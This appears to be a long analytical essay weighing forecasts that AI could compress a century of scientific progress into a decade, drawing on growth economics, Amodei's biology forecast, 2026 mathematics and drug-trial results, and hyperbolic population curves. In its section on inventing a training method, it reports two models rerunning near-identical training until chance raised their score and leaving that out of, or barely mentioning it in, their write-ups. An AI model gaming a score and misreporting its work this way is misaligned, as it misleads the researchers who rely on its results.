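So far, the calculation treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which S combines cognitive work, C, with physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^γ × P^(1−γ)

MacAskill and Moorhouse set γ at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. If P does not grow, the initial jump in cognitive work has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and cognitive work then has to grow 57 percent a year instead of 40. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase over the decade. With steady growth, the requirement works out to about 80,000-fold, far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

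The table gives exact solutions for several growth rates, starting from productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year. The 3.2-fold row shows the conservative scenario with the less favourable conversion from training efficiency to running costs.

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Growth over the decade | Rise in productivity | Years of ordinary progress | Years if physical inputs stay fixed |
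|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 81 | 47 |
| 2.2-fold | 2,700-fold | 3.5-fold | 100 | 57 |
| 3.2-fold | 100,000-fold | 9-fold | 176 | 103 |
| 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 33-fold | 279 | 171 |
| 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | 3,750-fold | 659 | 429 |

The result is robust within this family of formulas, but by a smaller margin than the headline suggests. If physical inputs stay fixed and efficiency gains in training carry over poorly to running costs, the conservative scenario yields almost exactly a century of progress. If algorithms stop improving and only the supply of computing power doubles each year, it yields less than a century.

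A different formula weakens the argument more. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with the point that a growing population of AI researchers might first do all the work that can run in parallel, then have little left to do but wait for experiments that must happen one after another. They represent this by making the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. They find that a ten million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and concede that the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear. The case is weaker than this figure suggests, because progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. Its average over the ten years is about seven times today's rate, which gives 70 years of progress. The formula also leaves out the growing difficulty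 of research.

### Weak links

In the formula with physical inputs, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Many growth economists doubt this. They see production as a set of *weak links*, essential tasks that cannot replace one another. Any task that fails to speed up then becomes a *bottleneck* that limits the whole process.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this idea to research. About a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings, materials and other non-labour inputs. Jones calculates that if all of these became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still do the rest at the old speed. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

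The share of research tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI takes over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, it must be infinitely productive at them to speed up research tenfold, and with a smaller share a tenfold speed-up is impossible. If it takes over 80 percent, machines need to become only about ten times as productive for the same tenfold speed-up. At 90 percent, the theoretical limit is a 225-fold speed-up.

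These figures depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones's estimate of that strength comes partly from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found strong bottlenecks in the typical field. But that study compared teams of people, and machines may combine with other inputs differently.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI can do almost all the cognitive work in research, which is more extreme than most of Jones's examples. Under Jones's formula, if every human task became free while the cost of everything else stayed the same, progress would at first be nine times as fast. That is very close to the rate needed for a century of progress in a decade. But the remaining problems would keep getting harder, so the pace would not last without more laboratories and equipment, and much depends on how quickly these can be added.

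MacAskill and Moorhouse expect experimental capacity to grow considerably, because society would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, move people into running experiments, and later automate the experiments with robots. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments, reanalysing old data and replacing some experiments with simulations. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that physical inputs stay fixed. It is a weaker answer to the objection that some experiments involve unavoidable waiting, since better design can reduce the number of steps in a drug trial but can't make a patient's disease run its course faster.

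*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the weak-links argument to the whole economy. (Charles Jones also worked with Bloom on the diminishing-returns estimates.) In the paper's model, automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research leads to more automation. Growth accelerates, but slowly, because people still do some essential tasks and improve at them by only about 0.5 percent a year.

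If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

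Both sets of numbers are historical analogies, one drawn from American business and the other from the computer industry, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether growth explodes in the next 40 years. The historical measurements are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

In a reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads innovation evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would have an intense incentive to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers, whose numbers can grow in ways the human population cannot. Coey does not build a model with these features and admits that suggesting them is much easier than building one.

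Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that feed into one another. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Much the same condition separates the slow and fast cases in Jones and Tonetti. Neither paper can establish how fast automation will spread, because each model depends on assumptions that supply much of the answer. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

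### Reaching parity and growing afterwards

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity mostly because of recent trends. In early 2025, the best AI systems could match experts on some machine-learning problems with a time limit of about four hours, and the length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such tests use tidy, self-contained problems, while researchers have to choose directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results. As of late 2026, AI has been much better at mathematics than at inventing training methods, which is consistent with this caveat.

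In 2025 the forecaster Ege Erdil made one of the more detailed cases for longer timelines. Erdil's median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance that it could within ten. Part of the case rested on the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA. If that revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach the world's total wages for remote work in seven or eight years, but Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

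Erdil also estimated that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced, or about 10^15 operations per second for each person. At the end of 2024, all the world's NVIDIA data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, roughly 1/2,500 of what all human brains provide.

This objection is much weaker against parity in research than against the automation of all remote work. The world has about ten million researchers, whose brains together perform about 10^22 operations per second by Erdil's estimate. That is 2.5 times what the chips provided at the end of 2024. Companies use only some of their chips for research, and early AI researchers may be far less efficient than brains. But even if these factors raised the requirement a hundredfold, growth of 2.5-fold a year would meet it in about six years. Erdil also doubts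 an early date because a researcher's job is much messier than writing code and interpreting results, an objection that is harder to answer with arithmetic.

Erdil's doubts about growth *after* parity are more damaging. AI research uses a lot of computing power for experiments, and many algorithmic improvements seem to work only at large scale. If so, algorithmic progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, however many AI researchers were working on it. This matters for the conservative scenario, in which efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for a decade without larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same possibility, along with shortages of data and of human labour for any research tasks that AI cannot do.

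Automated research could also push the other way, since better AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would allow more and better AI researchers. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research labour. Otherwise each round of progress adds less labour than the next round needs, and growth slows. The paper adds that smarter models are not enough to sustain the acceleration, because making models cheaper to run is what increases the number of AI researchers.

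MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that returns in several areas of software have been high enough to sustain accelerating progress. But Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone would sustain it. It gives 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip designs and 80 percent for one in which AI expands chip production. These figures are judgements. The loops with better odds are likely to take longer because they depend on factories.

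Erdil gave a software-only acceleration a much lower chance, about 10 percent within a decade, but conceded that the arguments against it were not very strong. Erdil still expects explosive growth eventually, once AI has automated much of the economy and once computing power, data and machinery can all expand together. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which Erdil wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, derives that result from standard growth models. If people can reinvest output in more AI workers, as they can in more machines, each round of growth makes the next one larger. Erdil therefore disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about timing and which parts of the economy AI must automate first.

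*From AGI to ASI* (2026) replies more generally to the worry about diminishing returns. It accepts that research gets harder, but says it is a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect, and suggests that the growing difficulty may slow progress only slightly. This is a persuasive argument against the view that nothing much will happen, but the effect could be far from negligible and still produce only 30 or 50 years of progress in a decade.

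### What the century measures

The replay of 1925 to 2025 illustrates a century of progress with nuclear fission, the moon landing and the missile crisis. In the model, the same century is a 3.5-fold rise in average productivity. Historic importance and productivity growth don't always go together. Nuclear weapons changed politics far more than they changed productivity, while a cheaper way of running warehouses might raise productivity without being a historic discovery.

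The difference matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on averages to answer the objection about bottlenecks. They argue that slow fields do not set the overall pace, so there could be a century of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that depend on simulation advanced enough. Such a decade would be remarkable, but it might produce few of the weapons, medicines and machines that make the replay vivid.

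A few fields also seem unlikely to raise average productivity that much. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote, an industry whose products become much cheaper often shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, if AI made all the tasks now done by software infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2 percent, or less with their preferred numbers. If it did the same for cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent. To raise total output 3.5-fold, the infinitely productive part of the economy would have to account for about 95 percent of spending, or still about 70 percent if bottlenecks were somewhat weaker.

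Discoveries may also raise productivity less reliably than the model assumes. The estimate of β compares the number of researchers with productivity growth, and so treats slower growth per researcher as a sign that ideas are harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead tracked patents at American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, even when counting only influential or breakthrough patents. Firms with more new patents still grew faster, and this link did not weaken, but other factors increasingly held growth back. Patents capture only some ideas, so this does not refute Bloom and colleagues. But if Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce discoveries faster than the model predicts while productivity lags. The Economic Innovation Group, in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*,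 likewise expects barriers to putting ideas into practice to persist even if machines generate a great many new ones.

The crises of a compressed century could arrive even if productivity grows slowly. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damaging one essential link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output but still help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

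## Which kinds of progress speed up and which do not

The century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast is an average over all technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar forecast for biology and medicine. He expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in that field within 5 to 10 years of its development, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". By powerful AI he means a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a large population of expert-level systems that can design experiments and direct people or laboratory robots to run them.

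### The compressed 21st century

The argument has five steps:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or for intervening in them precisely, such as the gene editor CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.
3. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.
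4. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.
5. Powerful AI would supply the missing talent.

Amodei supports the second step with three observations. The same few scientists often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Finally, successful projects are often small and were not thought promising, which suggests that discoveries depend on ingenuity and not just large budgets.

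The CRISPR delay is good evidence that ideas were scarcer than experiments in that case. The repeated successes by the same scientists are weaker evidence, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets better laboratories and more assistants, which may explain the next one. Amodei also mentions that promising work, such as the research behind mRNA vaccines, often waited years for support. In such cases the idea already existed, and more ideas would not have persuaded the people who ignored it.

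The fourth step greatly affects the total. Suppose major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Biology as a whole then moves 5.5 times as fast and makes 55 years of progress in ten years, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range. To reach the top, nearly everything else in biology has to speed up tenfold too.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

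Amodei treats intelligence as economists treat labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a field may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. Amodei names five limiting factors:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies can take decades;
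- the need for data, especially clean data that separate one biological effect from thousands of others;
- intrinsic complexity, which in chaotic systems means that even an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly;
- constraints from humans, including regulation, bureaucracy and people's reluctance to change their habits;
- the laws of physics.

Only the laws of physics are absolute limits on progress. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time, for instance by using cell cultures to learn things that used to require experiments on live animals.

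These limits explain why Amodei is open to AI producing 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one. Both are at least 100 times the usual pace, so his objection cannot be to the speed itself. He objects because some experiments must be done in sequence, since scientists need the result of one to design the next.

As a simplified example, suppose each major discovery takes two years of experiments that no amount of intelligence can shorten, and AI can work on 200 discoveries at once. It would finish none in the first year but 1,000 within ten years, as many as would take a thousand years at the present rate of one a year. If each discovery in a chain depends on the one before, however, AI could complete only five of them in that decade, compared with up to 50 in an ordinary century.

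The compressed decade could produce far more discoveries than a century and still make less progress in fields where each discovery depends on earlier ones. Amodei doesn't count how many past discoveries were independent, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Research on ageing is an extreme case, since Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

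### Too tame or too fast

Amodei expected a minority of readers to find these forecasts tame, and some did. They object that the essay keeps AI close to the level of the best human scientists for 5 to 10 years, even though so many scientists of that quality would presumably build a better AI. A much more capable AI might find ways around delays that look unavoidable to us, or design robots that run experiments far faster than people can.

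Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than one might imagine because factors other than intelligence will determine the pace of progress. This answers the objection only in part, because Amodei also expects AI to work around most of those factors, and more intelligence should help with that too. But someone would have to build and test faster laboratories before they could speed anything up, so the objection is stronger against Amodei's forecast for the tenth year than against the forecast for the first few.

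Other critics expect trials, poor data and slow institutions to hold biology close to its usual pace. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a general form of this view, drawn from Narayanan's work. Developers can correct a self-driving car's failures only after the car encounters them on real roads. Gathering that data takes time, and people may refuse to be test subjects in the meantime. The same reasoning applies more strongly to medicine, where a failure can injure a patient.

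The record so far gives these critics some support. Amodei concedes that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been moving into biology for 30 years without the transformative effect many hoped for. Biologists often say that AI can analyse their data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei answers that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including running new experiments. That answers the complaint only if there are enough laboratories and robots to carry out the experiments the AI proposes.

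Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish could become normal for a drug.

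But covid vaccines were a favourable case for quick testing, because the disease was spreading so fast that researchers needed only a few months to see whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. When a disease progresses over several years, a more effective drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs much more than it shortens the trial.

### Mathematics and medicine in September 2026

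If today's models are not yet powerful AI, the 5 to 10 years have not begun, and nothing that happened in 2026 can confirm or refute the forecast. The year's events still show which fields respond first to a large increase in machine intelligence.

Mathematics has responded fastest. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of round-the-clock work by a single agent.

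The 88 hours do not include the decades of human mathematics the agents drew on. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished research by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that research. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, also heavily AI-assisted, which needs no outside force. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed the same month.

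These results soon went beyond what experts had said AI could do. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's earlier remark that AI was good at exploring a long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". At that point AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems, and some six hundred remained.

Hardly any of Amodei's limits apply to mathematics. An agent needs no laboratory, patients or new data, and a proof checker can detect mistakes without a human referee. Thousands of agents can also try different approaches at once, and only one has to succeed.

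On 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The company describes the trial in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

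This last stage alone takes three or four times as long as the year Amodei allows for the whole process. Only two or three such stages could fit in a decade one after another, even if everything between them took no time. If a drug now takes 12 years to develop, including three and a half for the final stage, an AI that made all the earlier work instantaneous would bring the drug to patients only 3.4 times as fast.

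However, the length of a trial does not limit how many drugs companies can test at once. If they started ten times as many trials each year, approvals would also come ten times as often after an initial delay. Amodei's forecast is about this rate, so the slowness of a single trial is not a decisive objection to it. The supply of volunteers may be a harder limit. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so to run ten times as many trials with the same total number of patients, companies would need drugs with effects about three times as large as today's. Amodei hopes for drugs this effective. Rentosertib's trial may show whether one early AI-designed drug works, but not whether drugs in general will improve that much.

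### Uneven progress inside AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how much it can speed up. Much of the work is writing code, which a computer can run immediately, but researchers also have to wait for expensive experiments and decide which ideas are worth testing. It matters more than most fields because faster AI research could speed up other fields.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

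| Length of task for a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success improved faster on the longer tasks, nearly tripling in seven months. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures do not measure ability alone. If researchers learned to give agents only suitable tasks, success would rise even if the model stayed the same.

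The differences between kinds of work are just as large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single success rate for "AI research" would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind it included.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If agents completed 46 percent of tasks without taking any staff time and were no help with the rest, researchers would get through the tasks 1.9 times as fast. In practice, people also spend time checking the results. In answer to a hypothetical question in the same OpenAI report, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without, a labour gain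 of about 1.7-fold. Neither calculation accounts for the computing power that experiments need, so the gain in overall progress is probably smaller.

### Inventing a training method

Most of OpenAI's tasks are parts of a project that a human researcher has already chosen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to test the whole process, from finding an idea to showing that it works. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would do as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

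On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and at equal running times the gain was 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's final write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

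Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not match it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea, as well as finding one, remains a bottleneck.

One human invention is a narrow basis for judging AI research, and most human researchers would probably not match a published breakthrough in a single attempt either. But another test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists behind the original research rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks where success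 is easy to verify.

This may also explain the contrast with mathematics. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had a precise question and a checker that could verify whether they had answered it. Epoch's agents had a score to improve, but noise could raise the score without any discovery. They also had to decide what was worth trying, and each attempt used up part of a limited budget.

### Has AI progress itself sped up?

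Researchers can also look for acceleration by measuring the models that AI research produces. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Pretraining loss* measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code.

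*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and about 17 percent a year afterwards.

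The sevenfold figure comes from less than a year of data after the break, and it depends on how slow the earlier years were. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The fitted lines give an average fall of about 0.05 a year over the whole period since 2022, roughly double the early rate. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than the slope since February.

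The shape of the curve may also be an artifact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during the period.

Loss also does not measure much of what makes models useful. OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released over almost three years, had similar losses, although the later ones were far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, though their losses were about the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's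 chief science officer, confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all.

The acceleration differs in size and date on other measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 percent faster that October. Both changes came while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely moving. In 2026 there was a sharp break in the loss but none in two capability indexes. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The Swedish news site Techkoll covers their note in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*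 (2026).

The estimated acceleration is 1.4-fold, 1.9-fold or sevenfold, depending on the measure and the years covered. None of these figures measures how much of the acceleration AI caused. Human researchers, larger budgets and more chips all contributed.

### What one multiplier hides

An overall multiplier such as "ten times faster" does not distinguish between fields that may have little effect on one another and steps that every project needs. Suppose theoretical work becomes 100 times as fast and laboratory work stays the same. The average speed is then about 50 times the old pace, which is a reasonable summary if mathematicians and biologists work separately. But a project to develop a medicine may need both kinds of work. If it used to spend half its time on each, it now goes only about twice as fast, because the laboratory work takes as long as before.

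A single project can go ten times as fast only if the steps that do not speed up took no more than a tenth of the original time. Mathematics can easily meet this condition. Some AI research may meet it, at least where experiments are small. Drug development does not meet it as long as final trials take three or four years, although it might still produce many more drugs.

The multiplier also depends on how much weight each field gets. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model measures progress by productivity, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contribute almost nothing for years. Someone who counted major discoveries instead could conclude that 2026 had been an extraordinary year.

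Amodei expects AI to speed up some kinds of progress more than others. He applies the figure of 50 to 100 years of progress to biology and neuroscience, but is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions slow it. He gives no multiplier for peace or democracy, because AI can help both sides in a conflict.

Uneven progress also makes comparisons with a future year misleading. In an ordinary century, mathematics, instruments, medicine and law develop together, and each field has time to adjust to the others. After ten years of very uneven progress, mathematics might have advanced by a century, medicine by twenty years and law by only ten. The result would differ from the world of 2126 even if a weighted average of the fields came to a hundred years of progress.

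## Hyperbolic curves fitted to human history

MacAskill, Moorhouse and Amodei reason from what AI could do for research. Other forecasters fit a curve to the long record of world population and output, then extend it into this century. Unlike a milestone chart, such a curve does not depend on which events someone lists, and it gives a date that can turn out to be wrong. The best-known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

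### Growth that speeds itself up

A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed growth rate, so it doubles at regular intervals. At 1 percent a year a population doubles about every 70 years, whether it starts with a thousand people or a billion. In *hyperbolic growth* the growth rate rises with size, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is

N = C ÷ (T − t)

where N is population, t is the current year, T is the year in which the curve reaches infinity and C is a constant. World population was about 3 billion in 1960. If T is 2026, there were 66 years left, so C is 3 billion × 66, or 198 billion. Dividing 198 billion by the number of years left gives the population in any other year.

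On this curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. After 1960 the first doubling takes 33 years, the second 16.5 and the third about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 66 years between 1960 and T. The growth rate is 1 ÷ (T − t), which is 1.5 percent a year in 1960 and 3.8 percent in 2000.

The table compares the formula with the estimates used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) for years up to 1990, and with later counts.

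| Year | Formula (millions) | Actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 16 | 4 |
| AD 1 | 98 | 170 |
| 1500 | 376 | 425 |
| 1800 | 876 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,571 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 3,000 | 3,019 |
| 1980 | 4,304 | 4,450 |
| 1990 | 5,500 | 5,333 |
| 2000 | 7,600 | 6,100 |
| 2020 | 33,000 | 7,800 |

From 1800 to 1990 the formula stays within about 6 percent of the estimates, a close fit for a curve with two adjustable numbers. After 1990 the error grows quickly. DeLong (1998) put world population at 6 billion in 1998, while the formula gave 7.1 billion. By 2020 the formula gave more than four times the actual population.

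The formula's failure showed in the growth rate before it showed in the population figures. A curve can keep matching a quantity for years after the process behind it has changed. Annual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and then fell. By 1980 it was 1.8 percent, while the formula required 2.2 percent, but the formula's population figure was still only 3 percent off.

### The doomsday paper

The date comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to copy one another. Their formula was slightly more general than the simple hyperbola because it raised the remaining time to a power, which they estimated from the data. The estimate was 0.99, very close to the simple hyperbola's power of 1. The curve reached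 infinity in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the typical error of the fit was about 7 percent.

The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November. November 13 is a Friday that year and also von Foerster's birthday. The choice of day was a joke, since a margin of 5.5 years is too wide to justify naming one.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, in which case the growth rate should rise with population size.

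The paper also argued for birth control. Its headline claim was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and it called for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just over two children. Birth rates have since fallen a long way, so the condition was not met. The engineers therefore did not make a false prediction, but their case is a warning to anyone who extends a curve because it has fitted well so far.

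One of the paper's arguments for its reliability is weaker than it looks, because it measures errors against the paper's own forecast. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne's estimate of doomsday would have fallen within 300 years of 2027, the date their curve gave, Elizabeth I's within 110 and Napoleon's within 30. The shrinking errors show that the estimates settled down as data accumulated, which they would also have done if the final date was wrong.

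The formula also fails when extended backwards. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The engineers acknowledged this and explained that their assumption about communication makes no sense that far back.

### When the pattern began and ended

The physicist Yakovenko (2025) revisited the question in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and plotting 1 ÷ N instead of N. Under the simple formula, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero in year T, so departures from the pattern are easy to see and nobody has to choose T in advance.

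The line is straight for only about three centuries, from around 1700 to 2000. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially, increasing 2.7-fold about every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would reach infinity in 3130 and would have produced only about 0.8 billion people by now. Around 1700, growth became about four times as fast and began to follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. After 2000, the data departed from that curve too.

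If Yakovenko is right, the engineers' two-thousand-year law mostly describes the period since 1700. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The exact date, 1693, is only the point where two fitted curves cross, and it falls several decades before the factories and steam engines that are supposed to explain the change.

Yakovenko then makes his own forecast by replacing the infinity with a symmetrical peak. Population reaches 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The curve fits three centuries of data very well, but its symmetrical fall comes from the choice of formula and is hard to believe. It means an average net loss of 75 million people a year, more than the number who now die each year, so births would have to stop almost completely.

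### More people, more ideas

Economists have tried to explain why growth would speed up at all. Kremer builds the explanation from three assumptions:

1. Output depends on technology, population and a fixed amount of land.
2. When people have more than they need to subsist, population grows until they no longer do. Technology therefore limits population.
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.

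The third assumption relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer can use the same design for a plough, even though they cannot all share one plough, and inventing the design takes the same effort however many people benefit.

Together the assumptions form a loop, in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. In symbols,

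growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

where p is population, g is each person's research productivity and α measures how strongly output depends on labour. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. Since g and α are constants, the growth rate is proportional to population, which is the simple hyperbola again.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. Average growth also rose from one long period to the next. It was under 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600.

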